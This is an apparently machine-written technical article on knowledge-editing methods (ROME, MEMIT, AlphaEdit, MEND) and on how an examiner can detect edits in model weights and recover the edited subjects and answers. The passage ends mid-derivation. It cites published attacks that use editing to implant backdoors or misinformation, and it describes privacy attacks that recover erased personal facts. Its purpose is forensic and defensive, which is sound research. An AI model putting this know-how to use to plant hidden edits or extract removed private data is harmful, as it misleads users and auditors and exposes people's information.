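# Detecting knowledge edits in a language model's weights and recovering what was edited

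## Edited facts, edited matrices and what an examiner may have

Knowledge editing techniques change a language model's answer about a particular fact without retraining the model. Developers might use them when a country gets a new head of government, when the model has a date wrong, or when it has memorised somebody's phone number. Retraining a large model for one correction costs far too much. An editing method instead calculates a small change to a few of the model's weight matrices (the grids of numbers that training produced) and adds it to them, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The change stays in the model file permanently, so anyone who has the file can look for it.

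Two kinds of people have a reason to look for edits. One is an auditor who suspects a planted falsehood. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites published attacks that used editing to implant backdoors, spread misinformation and bias, or jailbreak a model. Some of these methods need only one example per fact. A model with one planted falsehood answers nearly every question normally, so an auditor who can only ask questions must first guess the falsehood's topic.

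The other is a privacy attacker. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it no longer gives out Alice's phone number. The original model still holds the number, but finding it among billions of parameters is hopeless if you don't know to ask about Alice. The edit reveals her name. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, built an attack that exploits this leak, and they note that a regulator could use the same procedure to check that an update contains only the corrections its developer claims. Both uses depend on the same trace in the weights, so a developer who disguises an edit to protect Alice also hides it from the auditor.

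### A fact as a triple

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and answer, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). A GPT model given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" continues with "Seattle". An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the old answer o with a new answer o′, here Paris. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with this edit.

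After a good edit, the model should also output "Paris" when the question is rephrased (generalization), still place Pike Place Market in Seattle (specificity), and still write fluent text rather than repeating "Paris". An edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. For an examiner, this means that the edit's trace is tied to the subject, and that the edited model may contradict itself when the question is reversed.

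Most experiments on editing draw their facts from one of two datasets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. Each record contains a true fact, a false replacement, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the old answer. They chose false replacements because a model gives them a low probability before editing, so a successful edit must have substantially changed the model's predictions.

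The other dataset, zsRE, comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which turned relations into natural-language questions to train systems that extract facts from text. Editing researchers later reused the questions. A zsRE edit usually inserts a correct answer, so it looks more like maintenance than sabotage.

CounterFact contains only 749 distinct answers for its 20,391 subjects, so an examiner can guess a new answer in it much more easily than one a real attacker would write.

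### The MLP as a store

Editors choose which weights to change based on a theory about where models store facts. These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of two parts to each vector. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP part (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each token's vector separately, using two matrices with a non-linear function between them.

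Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that the MLP works as a lookup table. The first matrix holds patterns to match against the input, and the second holds what to add to the output when a pattern matches. MLPs make up about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so the table could be large. To test the idea, they sampled 160 patterns from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students what the texts had in common. The students found at least one recognisable theme for every pattern; one pattern, for example, responded to text about television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of patterns per layer, so a fact about the Space Needle probably isn't stored in a single entry.

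Meng and colleagues took a coarser view, on which the editors are based. They treat the whole second matrix, W, as one key-value store. The input to W is the key vector k, and its output is the value.

They also measured where in the model the lookup happens, using an experiment they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts. In a second run they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single internal state to its clean value, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. The position makes sense because it is the first point at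 which the model has processed the entire name. GPT-2 splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so for the Space Needle the decisive token is "le".

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a theoretical paper on how MLP layers can store facts, describes the probing and editing work since then as strong evidence that MLPs are a place where models store facts.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing cited in *MLPs are Hebbians* on a wider range of models. The results for GPT and Llama models supported the view that MLPs are central to recalling facts. But in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did. This is a problem for the theory but less of one for an examiner, who needs to know where the editor wrote, even if the model learned the fact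 elsewhere. Youssef and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both ran MLP-editing methods on Qwen2.5, and the edits worked.

### Four editors

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, changes one fact by changing one matrix, the second MLP matrix of a middle layer. It works in three steps:

1. It runs texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model, with random words in front, and averages the vectors that reach the matrix at the last token. The average is the key vector.
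2. It searches for an output vector that would make the model continue with "Paris". A penalty in the search keeps the model's completion of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the tower remains a tower. The gap between this output and the present one is the residual vector, d.
3. It adds a change to the matrix that produces the new output for this key and disturbs other keys as little as possible. To judge the disturbance it uses a covariance matrix, C, which summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces.

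MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), extends this to a batch edit, which changes thousands of facts in one calculation. It spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, so that each matrix changes only a little. Sequential edits are instead made one at a time, each on top of the last. After edits to 10,000 zsRE facts, GPT-J got 96.7% of the edited answers right with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME applied 10,000 times in a row.

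Long sequences of edits can also wreck the rest of the model, a failure known as collapse. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this by adding a filter to the MEMIT approach. Before a change is added to the matrix, the filter removes whatever part of it would act on the keys of knowledge worth preserving, again estimated from Wikipedia. In theory those keys then give exactly the same outputs as before, but the filter has to treat some small effects as zero, so the outputs can still change slightly.

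ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods, which pick certain MLP matrices and compute the change by formula. MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), instead starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would push the weights to learn one correction, such as replacing Theresa May with Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to spoil other answers, so MEND uses small auxiliary networks trained to convert the raw gradient into a more targeted change. Because those networks shape the result, an examiner can't assume that a method for decoding ROME's formula will work on a MEND edit.

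Some editing methods store the new fact in an external memory or put it in the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Examining the weight matrices will not detect these edits.

### Rank, norm and SVD

Three ideas from linear algebra do most of the work in reading an edit, and two-by-two matrices are enough to show them. Let W be the original matrix and ΔW the weight difference, the change that an editor adds:

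$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-4&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}4&8\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}6&7\\-2&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. The second row of ΔW is half the first, so ΔW has rank one and can be written as one column, (4, 2), times one row, (1, 2). The edited matrix W′ has rank two because neither of its rows is a multiple of the other.

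The row of ΔW determines which inputs the edit affects, and the column determines the direction in which the output moves. For the key (1, 2), W outputs (0, 0) and W′ outputs (20, 10). For the key (2, −1), both matrices output (5, −10), so the edit has no effect. In a real edit, then, the row carries information about the subject and the column about the answer.

A norm measures a matrix's overall size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 5 for W, 10 for ΔW and about 11.2 for W′. The spectral norm is the greatest length a matrix can give to an input of length one, which is 10 for W′. The two norms can differ a lot for a large matrix, so a reported norm is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is.

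Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. The rows of different pieces are at right angles to each other, and so are the columns. The sizes are called singular values. For W′ they are 10 and 5, and the corresponding pieces are ΔW and W. An examiner who has never seen the original matrix could therefore recover it exactly by dropping the largest piece. A bottom-rank approximation is what remains after dropping the k largest pieces.

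This works neatly because the example was designed with an edit that is larger than the original matrix and at right angles to it. A real MLP matrix has thousands of pieces, and an edit may not line up with the largest one.

### What the examiner has, and what to look for

The best-placed examiner has the weights of both the original and the edited model. This is realistic when someone publishes a modified copy of a known open-weight model. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives ΔW. Sun and colleagues call this the white-box setting, but they also give their attacker the editing algorithm and its settings, the covariance matrix, and a list of candidate subjects and relations that includes the correct ones. They later show that a rough estimate of the covariance matrix is enough, but the candidate list is a bigger assumption.

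An examiner may instead have only the edited model's weights, perhaps because nobody knows which original model they came from. In Youssef and colleagues' strict version of this case, the examiner sees the edited matrix and all the untouched weights, but not the original matrix, the prompt or any part of the fact. The examiner therefore can't subtract the original matrix from the edited one, and any evidence has to come from oddities in the edited matrix itself.

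An examiner with only the outputs can query both models and compare the probabilities they give to each next token. Sun and colleagues call this the gray-box setting and use it as a baseline. They used MEMIT to edit CounterFact facts in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then counted how many of the edited subjects an examiner found with the weights and with only the outputs. For a batch of 10 facts, the examiner found 100% with the weights and 96% with the outputs. For 100 facts, the figures were 99% and 68%, because the effects of so many edits on the outputs are hard to tell apart.

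An edited model's outputs can still reveal the original answers. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found a piece of text that, when placed before a question, restored the original model's top prediction for 49.0% of the edited facts not used in the search for that text. Anyone can paste such a text into a chat window, but the search used 1,000 known edits and gradients from inside the edited model.

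A full report on the Space Needle edit would state that someone edited the model, that the change is in, say, the 18th layer, and that it covers one fact. It would also name the subject (Space Needle), the relation (is located in), the new answer (Paris) and the old answer (Seattle). Few examiners need all of this. The auditor mainly wants the subject and the new answer, while the privacy attacker wants the subject and the old answer.

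The order in which an examiner recovers the parts of an edit depends on which weights they have. With both the original and edited weights, the examiner can immediately see which layer changed, use the difference to find the subject, and then search for the relation. Prompting each model with the resulting question gives the old and new answers. With only the edited weights, Youssef and colleagues try to recover the new answer first, because it is what an attacker would want the model to output and because editing tends to make it far too prominent in the matrix. Knowing that the new answer is "Paris" rules out most of the facts an auditor would otherwise have to check, though it doesn't identify the subject as the Space Needle.

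## What an editing method writes into a weight matrix

Subtracting the original weight matrix from the edited one gives a difference matrix of millions of numbers. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute all of them from a short formula whose inputs are the key vectors of the edited subjects, the residual vectors that push the output towards the new answers, and a summary of ordinary text. An examiner who knows the formula knows where in the difference matrix to look for the subject and where for the answer. MEND uses trained networks instead of a fixed formula, but its changes have a similar structure.

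### ROME: one exact demand, least disturbance

For the subject's key k, the original matrix outputs Wk, and ROME wants it to output a new value v\* that makes the model continue with "Paris". The gap between them is the residual vector, d = v\* − Wk. So the weight difference has to satisfy

$$\Delta W\,k=d.$$

Infinitely many matrices do. ROME picks the one that least changes the outputs for ordinary keys. If the columns of a matrix K₀ are the keys from a large sample of text, then ΔW K₀ contains all the unwanted changes in output, and the task, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) writes it, is

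$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \lVert \Delta W K_0\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta W\,k=d.$$

Meng and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising something under a constraint. The method introduces an unknown vector Λ for the constraint and sets the derivative to zero, which leaves

$$\Delta W\,K_0K_0^{\top}=\Lambda k^{\top}.$$

The product K₀K₀ᵀ is the covariance matrix C. Multiplying both sides by its inverse gives ΔW = Λ kᵀC⁻¹. Putting that into the constraint gives Λ(kᵀC⁻¹k) = d, where the bracket is a single number, so Λ is just d divided by it:

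$$\Delta W=\frac{d\,k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The update is a column, d, times a row, kᵀC⁻¹, so it has rank one. Multiplying C by a constant does not change the update, because the constant cancels.

The row direction encodes the subject, because Meng and colleagues compute the key k using only the subject's name and the random text in front of it. An edit to the Space Needle's location and an edit to its architect would therefore have the same row direction. The key also depends only on weights before the edited matrix, and ROME doesn't change those weights. The original and edited models give the same key for "Space Needle", so an examiner can compute it from either.

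The column d carries the new answer mixed with other information. ROME searches for v\* with a prompt that includes the relation, so d reflects the relation as well as the answer. ROME then subtracts Wk, which is everything the layer used to add for the Space Needle. Seattle may be only a small part of that, so an examiner probably can't read the old answer directly off ΔW. But an examiner who has guessed the right subject can multiply ΔW by that subject's key and recover d exactly.

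### A worked edit

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad d=\begin{pmatrix}4\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting C gives a diagonal of ¼ and 1, so kᵀC⁻¹ is (0.5, 1). The denominator is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The update is then

$$\Delta W=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

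The second row is −½ times the first, so the matrix has rank one. Multiplying it by the key gives (1 × 2 + 2 × 1, −0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1) = (4, −2), which is d, as the constraint requires.

The rows of ΔW point along (1, 2), but the key vector points along (2, 1), because multiplying by C⁻¹ changed the direction by about 37 degrees. An examiner who compared the rows with the keys of candidate subjects could pick the wrong subject unless they first multiplied the rows by C to undo this change.

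The bend protects ordinary text. In this example, ordinary keys are large along the first coordinate and smaller along the second, so a change that responds mainly to the first would disturb many of them. An editor that ignored C would write d kᵀ/(kᵀk), with rows (1.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.4), which also sends k to d. Its Frobenius norm is 2, against 2.5 for ROME's update, but its total squared disturbance of ordinary keys is 13.6, against 10. ROME therefore makes a larger change to the matrix, which helps the examiner, while disturbing ordinary keys less.

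The edit changes the outputs for other keys in proportion to each key's dot product with the row. The key (0, 1) gets (2, −1) added to its output. This is half of d, so it pushes that subject towards the new answer too. The key (3, −2) gets (−1, 0.5), a quarter of d in the opposite direction, which pushes its subject away from the new answer.

### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

MEMIT changes N facts at once. Stack their keys as the columns of K and their residual vectors as the columns of D. ROME's exact constraint becomes a second penalty, and MEMIT minimises

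$$\lVert \Delta W K_0\rVert_F^2+\lVert \Delta W K-D\rVert_F^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW(C + KKᵀ) = DKᵀ, and so

$$\Delta W=D\,K^{\top}\left(C+KK^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

Because the two penalties compete, the scale of C now matters. Meng and colleagues set C to λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, where the weight λ is typically 15,000. A larger λ preserves more of the old knowledge but makes less of the intended edit.

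For a single fact the formula reduces to

$$\Delta W=\frac{d\,k^{\top}C^{-1}}{1+k^{\top}C^{-1}k},$$

which is ROME's update with 1 added to the denominator. As *O-Edit* (2024) notes, it too has rank one. In the worked example the denominator rises from 2 to 3, so the output moves by two-thirds of d, (2.67, −1.33), rather than the full (4, −2). The row direction doesn't change, and a method for finding the subject of a ROME edit should carry over. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) derives a batch editor called EMMET that goes back to exact constraints, one for every fact in the batch.

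The rank of a batch update is at most N, because every column of ΔW is a combination of the N columns of D. It is exactly N when the keys are linearly independent and so are the residual vectors. Sun and colleagues treat this as the normal case and use the rank to count the edited facts. But in MEMIT's published formula, a key depends only on the subject. Two edits about the Space Needle would share a key and together add only one to the rank, so the rank is strictly a count of edited subjects.

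A batch also blends its facts together. Sun and colleagues rewrite the update as

$$\Delta W=D\left(I+K^{\top}C^{-1}K\right)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1}.$$

The bracketed N-by-N matrix in the middle mixes the facts, so each row of ΔW is a combination of all N transformed keys. With ten edited subjects, an examiner can recover the ten-dimensional space that contains their keys, but not the individual keys. An SVD doesn't separate them either, because its singular vectors are orthogonal and the keys of real subjects usually aren't.

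MEMIT spreads each edit to GPT-J across layers 3 to 8. It first searches for the vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the model's internal state at layer 8. It then changes the layers in order to close the gap between the current layer 8 state and that vector. The change to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the change to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, where the change is meant to close the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each step because changing one layer alters the keys that later layers receive, and any shortfall at one layer therefore passes to the next.

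A MEMIT edit changes six matrices, all of which record the same facts. The shallowest is the cleanest to read because its keys are the only ones unaffected by changes to the others.

### AlphaEdit: writing where ordinary text is silent

AlphaEdit forbids some directions instead of penalising them. Fang and colleagues collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly ordinary keys point along it. The directions with eigenvalues of 0.01 or less become the columns of a matrix Û, and the projection matrix is P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps only the part that lies in these directions.

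For a batch of facts the update is

$$\Delta W=D\,K^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P+KK^{\top}P+I\right)^{-1},$$

where the columns of K_p are the keys of earlier edits, which AlphaEdit also tries not to disturb. The rank is again at most N. For the first single fact, this reduces to

$$\Delta W=\frac{d\,k^{\top}P}{1+k^{\top}Pk}.$$

The column is still d, but the row is now the part of the key that survives the projection.

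The worked example needs a third input, because ordinary text uses both of the existing ones. Suppose C has diagonal (4, 1, 0) and the key is (2, 1, 1). Then P keeps only the last coordinate, so the row of the update points along (0, 0, 1) and the two coordinates that made up most of the key are lost. An examiner can't recover them by multiplying by C, because P deletes them, whereas C⁻¹ only changed the key's direction. The examiner can still apply P to each candidate's key and compare the result with the row of the update.

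*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that the method computes its allowed subspace once, from a fixed text sample. The rows of every AlphaEdit update to a given matrix therefore lie in the same subspace, and multiplying the update by P, the projection onto that subspace, leaves it unchanged. An examiner could use this to test for AlphaEdit, but would need a similar text sample and the right cut-off to rebuild P.

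It isn't settled how much of AlphaEdit's protection comes from the projection itself. *FisherEdit* (2026) separates the projection from two other choices in the method, the cut-off and a penalty on the size of the update. The penalty adds the I to the formula, and it matters to an examiner because it limits how large the edit can be. If the projected key has length x, a single update has norm |d| × x/(1 + x²), which is at most |d|/2.

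### MEND: one term per token

The gradient that MEND starts from also has a simple form. Suppose a matrix W receives the input u and outputs z = Wu, and let δ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to z. Each weight W_ij multiplies input u_j and feeds output z_i, so its gradient is δ_i u_j. Written for the whole matrix, this is

$$\nabla_W L=\delta\,u^{\top},$$

again one column times one row. The input u does the job of the key, and δ says how the output ought to move.

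That holds for one token. A training example has many, and the gradients add up. Mitchell and colleagues pass each token's pair (u, δ) through a small trained network, which returns an altered pair (ũ, δ̃). The edit is then

$$\Delta W=-\alpha\sum_i \tilde{\delta}_i\,\tilde{u}_i^{\top},$$

with a learned step size α for each layer. The rank can be as high as the number of tokens in the question and answer, and Mitchell and colleagues put it at the order of 10 or even 100. The extra rank seems to be useful. They suspect that an earlier editor, KnowledgeEditor, failed on ten-token answers because it could only adjust the gradient with rank-one matrices.

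In GPT-style models, MEND edits both MLP matrices in each of the last three layers, six in total. A change to the first MLP matrix, or to the very end of the model, therefore suggests that the editor wasn't ROME. But the examiner can't use the rank of a MEND edit to infer how many facts changed, and the edit's rows need not line up with any subject's key, because MEND's trained editor network has altered them. Decoding ũ would require that network, which an attacker has no reason to publish. *HiEdit* (2026), a more recent editor in this family, relies on the same rank-one decomposition of the gradient.

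### How large one edit is

The Frobenius and spectral norms of a rank-one matrix are equal, and both are the length of the column times the length of the row. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) separately measured the norm of the matrix in the numerator of ROME's formula and the number in the denominator. They measured both for 1,000 ordinary CounterFact edits and for rare single edits that broke the model. Dividing the average numerator norm by the average denominator gives a rough size for the update.

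| Model | Ordinary edits: numerator / denominator | Rough size | Wrecking edits: numerator / denominator | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 79.91 / 9.60 | 8 | 168.55 / 0.04 | 4,200 |
| GPT-J | 88.69 / 12.78 | 7 | 140.27 / 0.04 | 3,500 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.52 / 2.63 | 6 | 4.57 / 0.01 | 460 |

The wrecking edits come from a bug. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang and colleagues independently found that the released ROME code mixes two keys. One is the average over random prefixes, as in the published formula. The other, k°, comes from the prompt with no prefix. The code computes

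$$\Delta W=\frac{(v_*-Wk^{\circ})\,k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k^{\circ}}.$$

The two keys are usually similar, and the difference is harmless. But in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J the first token of a text has a very unusual internal state, so a one-word subject at the start of a prompt gives a k° quite unlike k. The denominator then falls almost to zero, which makes the update extremely large. The worst such edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 69 to over 26,000. Llama 2 puts a special marker before every text, which mostly prevents this. Edits from only 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 records broke Llama 2, all with subjects that end in a full stop.

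Gupta and colleagues released a corrected version, r-ROME, which uses the averaged key throughout. The bug changes the column and the size of the update but not the row direction, so an examiner can look for the subject the same way whichever version the editor used.

An edit of size 8 is hard to interpret without the size of the matrix it changes, which Yang and colleagues don't give. The direction of the effect is clearer, since *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrix rose with every edit in its MEMIT and AlphaEdit runs on Llama 3.

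Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, measured how far an edit moves the model's internal states rather than its weights. Single edits moved the states relatively little in many of the edited layers, but one edit was often enough to push them beyond their normal variation in many individual directions, because some directions hardly vary at all. At layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value of the internal states was 194 and the smallest was about 0.000003.

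### When the edit surfaces in the edited matrix

An examiner without the original matrix has to find ΔW inside W′. Youssef and colleagues tested whether SVD could reveal it. They edited models with ROME, used SVD to split each edited matrix into rank-one pieces, and measured the highest cosine similarity between the rows of each piece and those of the true update. Their paper writes the key to the left of the matrix, so each row is a direction in the output space, where d lies.

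In GPT-2 XL, the first and largest piece had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the update, and later pieces hardly matched it. In GPT-J, the first piece reached 0.77 and the second 0.45. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern as GPT-J with lower values. In Llama 3, the first piece reached only 0.20, and the second, third and fourth had higher similarities. The pieces are at right angles to each other, so the squares of an update's similarities to all of them add up to one, and the first piece accounts for roughly 96% of the update's direction in GPT-2 XL, 59% in GPT-J and 4% in Llama 3. Even 0.20 is well above chance, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity below 0.02.

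The difference between the models depends on how large the edit is relative to the original matrix's largest singular value. Let σ be that singular value and s the size of the edit. An input of length one at right angles to the edit's row doesn't trigger the edit, so its output has length at most σ. An input of length one along the edit's row has an output of length at least s − σ. If s is much larger than σ, the edited matrix amplifies the edit's direction most. SVD puts the most amplified direction first, so the edit appears in the first component.

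A weak edit has no such advantage. Suppose the update from the worked example, which has size 2.5, enters this matrix of size 5:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3.5&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The old matrix and the edit are at right angles, so the SVD of W′ separates them, with the old matrix first at singular value 5 and the edit second at 2.5. If d were four times as long, the edit would have size 10 and come first. A real matrix has thousands of pieces, and the edit is not at right angles to all of them. When several are about the same size as the edit, SVD spreads the edit across them, which fits the Llama 3 result. Someone with the original matrix can avoid this problem by subtracting it from W′, however weak the edit is.

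The same reasoning suggests that MEMIT edits should be harder to see than ROME edits, since each matrix receives only a share of the change. Youssef and colleagues found that AlphaEdit edits do not stand out in the top pieces at all. They attribute this to the projection, though the cap on the size of the update probably contributes. MEND updates can have a rank of 10 or more, but when Youssef and colleagues removed only the largest piece from each edited matrix, the GPT models they tested almost never gave the new answer. Most of the edit must therefore lie in a single direction.

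## Finding the changed matrices and the edited subjects when both models are available

An examiner with both sets of weights subtracts one from the other to find which matrices changed, then counts the edited subjects and matches the difference against a list of names to identify them. Sun and colleagues built this into an attack called KSTER, which first identifies the subjects and then works out the relation for each.

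### Subtracting the checkpoints

The examiner loads both checkpoints (saved copies of the models' weights), subtracts one from the other matrix by matrix, and lists every matrix in which any entry differs. Both checkpoints need to use the same number format. Many released models come in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits of each number. If the original is in 32-bit format and the edited copy is in bf16, nearly every matrix will differ slightly, so the examiner should round the original to bf16 before subtracting.

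An examiner can find changed bf16 weights by comparing the stored bits of the two models. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a study of which weights change during training, uses a tolerance that scales with the weight and shows that this is equivalent to checking whether the bits are identical. The paper warns that a fixed tolerance, such as 0.00001, misjudges bf16 weights because the spacing between neighbouring bf16 numbers depends on their size. With that tolerance, a weight of 0.0005 can move by two steps and still look unchanged.

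The list of changed matrices already suggests which editor someone used:

- A change to the second MLP matrix of one middle layer points to ROME.
- Changes to that matrix in several neighbouring layers, such as 3 to 8 in GPT-J, point to MEMIT or AlphaEdit.
- Changes to both MLP matrices in each of the last three layers point to MEND.
- Changes all over the model, attention included, look more like fine-tuning.

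None of this is proof, since whoever runs an editor can choose other layers, but the locate-then-edit patterns are the first to check. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) concentrates on locate-then-edit methods because they are simple and effective, and therefore attractive to attackers.

### Counting the subjects by rank

A ROME edit has rank one, and a MEMIT or AlphaEdit batch normally has a rank equal to the number of different subjects in it. In exact arithmetic, the examiner could find this rank by running an SVD on ΔW and counting the non-zero singular values, but rounding in a real file makes almost all of them non-zero.

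The small matrices from the previous section show how this happens. There, W had rows (2, −1) and (4, −2), and the edit changed them to (3, 1) and (3.5, −3). Suppose the file format can hold only whole numbers, so that 3.5 becomes 4. The difference is now

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row is no longer a multiple of the first, so the rank has gone from one to two. The singular values have changed from 2.5 and 0 to about 2.41 and 0.41. Counting the non-zero values would give two edits, but one value is almost six times the other, which suggests one edit and some rounding.

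Real formats are much finer than this. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, gives the spacing for bf16. The closest other values bf16 can store are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away from a weight w, so rounding erases any change smaller than |w|/512. For example, a change of 0.00001 can't alter a weight larger than about 0.004. Rounding also slightly alters the changes that survive, because the new weight moves to the nearest number the format allows.

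Rounding weights to bf16 can erase a large part of a diffuse change. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, repeated the fine-tuning of a one-billion-parameter model with 32-bit weights and then rounded the result to bf16. After rounding, 48% of the weights were identical to the starting ones. A knowledge edit is less vulnerable to rounding because its whole change is concentrated in one or a few matrices.

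A rough calculation suggests that a ROME edit to GPT-J survives rounding to bf16. The edited matrix has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, and measurements by Yang and colleagues imply an edit with a Frobenius norm of about 7. Spread over 67 million entries, the typical change is 0.00085 per weight. If a typical weight is about 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.00012 apart, so the change covers about seven steps. Rounding adds an error of roughly 0.000035 per entry, which behaves much like random noise.

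Random noise also has singular values, and *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013), a paper on separating signal from noise in matrices, gives the limit that the largest one approaches. For this matrix, this limit is the error per entry times (√4,096 + √16,384), or about 0.007. The edit's singular value is about a thousand times larger.

Standard software can still get the count wrong. NumPy's rank function ignores singular values below a threshold that depends on the precision of the calculation. According to its documentation, the default threshold allows only for errors made in computing the SVD, and data with larger errors may need a different one. On the GPT-J example, the default in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.014, which happens to be just above the rounding noise, so the function would report one edit. In 64-bit arithmetic the threshold is far below a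 billionth, and the function would report 4,096. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025), which measures the rank of fine-tuning changes, raised the default threshold tenfold to exclude rounding error.

A better approach is to look for a gap in the singular values. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to work out a language model's width from its outputs. They sorted the singular values from largest to smallest, divided each by the next, and took the position of the largest ratio as the rank, because that is where real structure gives way to numerical error. The count was right or off by one on five of six test models. On the smallest, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

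*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) applies the same rule to differences between weight matrices, which is closer to the examiner's task. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a low-rank change to the weights, and the rule recovered every rank correctly.

A large batch of edits may not leave such a clean gap, especially when MEMIT has divided the change among several layers. If two subjects have similar keys, ΔW can have one strong singular value for what the keys share and a weak one for what distinguishes them, and the weak one may be too small to tell from the noise. In that case the examiner can estimate the noise from the matrix itself. With 100 edits and 4,096 singular values, the median singular value is pure noise, and *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* shows how to multiply it by a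 factor to get a cut-off. For a matrix shaped like GPT-J's, the recommended cut-off is about 15 to 20% above the largest value that noise alone would produce. The theory assumes equal noise everywhere, but bf16 makes larger errors on larger weights, so the cut-off is only a guide.

When it is unclear how many directions to keep, it is better to keep too many than to discard one that belongs to a real edit. The extra directions add a few false names, which the examiner can check later.

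A matrix with 4,096 rows can't have a rank above 4,096, so its rank couldn't be used to count the 10,000 facts that Meng and colleagues edited into GPT-J with MEMIT.

### From the difference to the edited keys

For ROME, each row of ΔW is a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹, where k is the subject's key, so multiplying ΔW by C gives rows that point along k.

MEMIT looks harder. Its update is ΔW = DKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of D are the residual vectors. Multiplying by C + KKᵀ would undo the inverse, but the examiner can't do that without already knowing K. Sun and colleagues get around this with the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a matrix plus a low-rank term. Writing G for KᵀC⁻¹K, which has one row and one column per fact, the identity gives

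$$(C+KK^{\top})^{-1}=C^{-1}-C^{-1}K(I+G)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1}.$$

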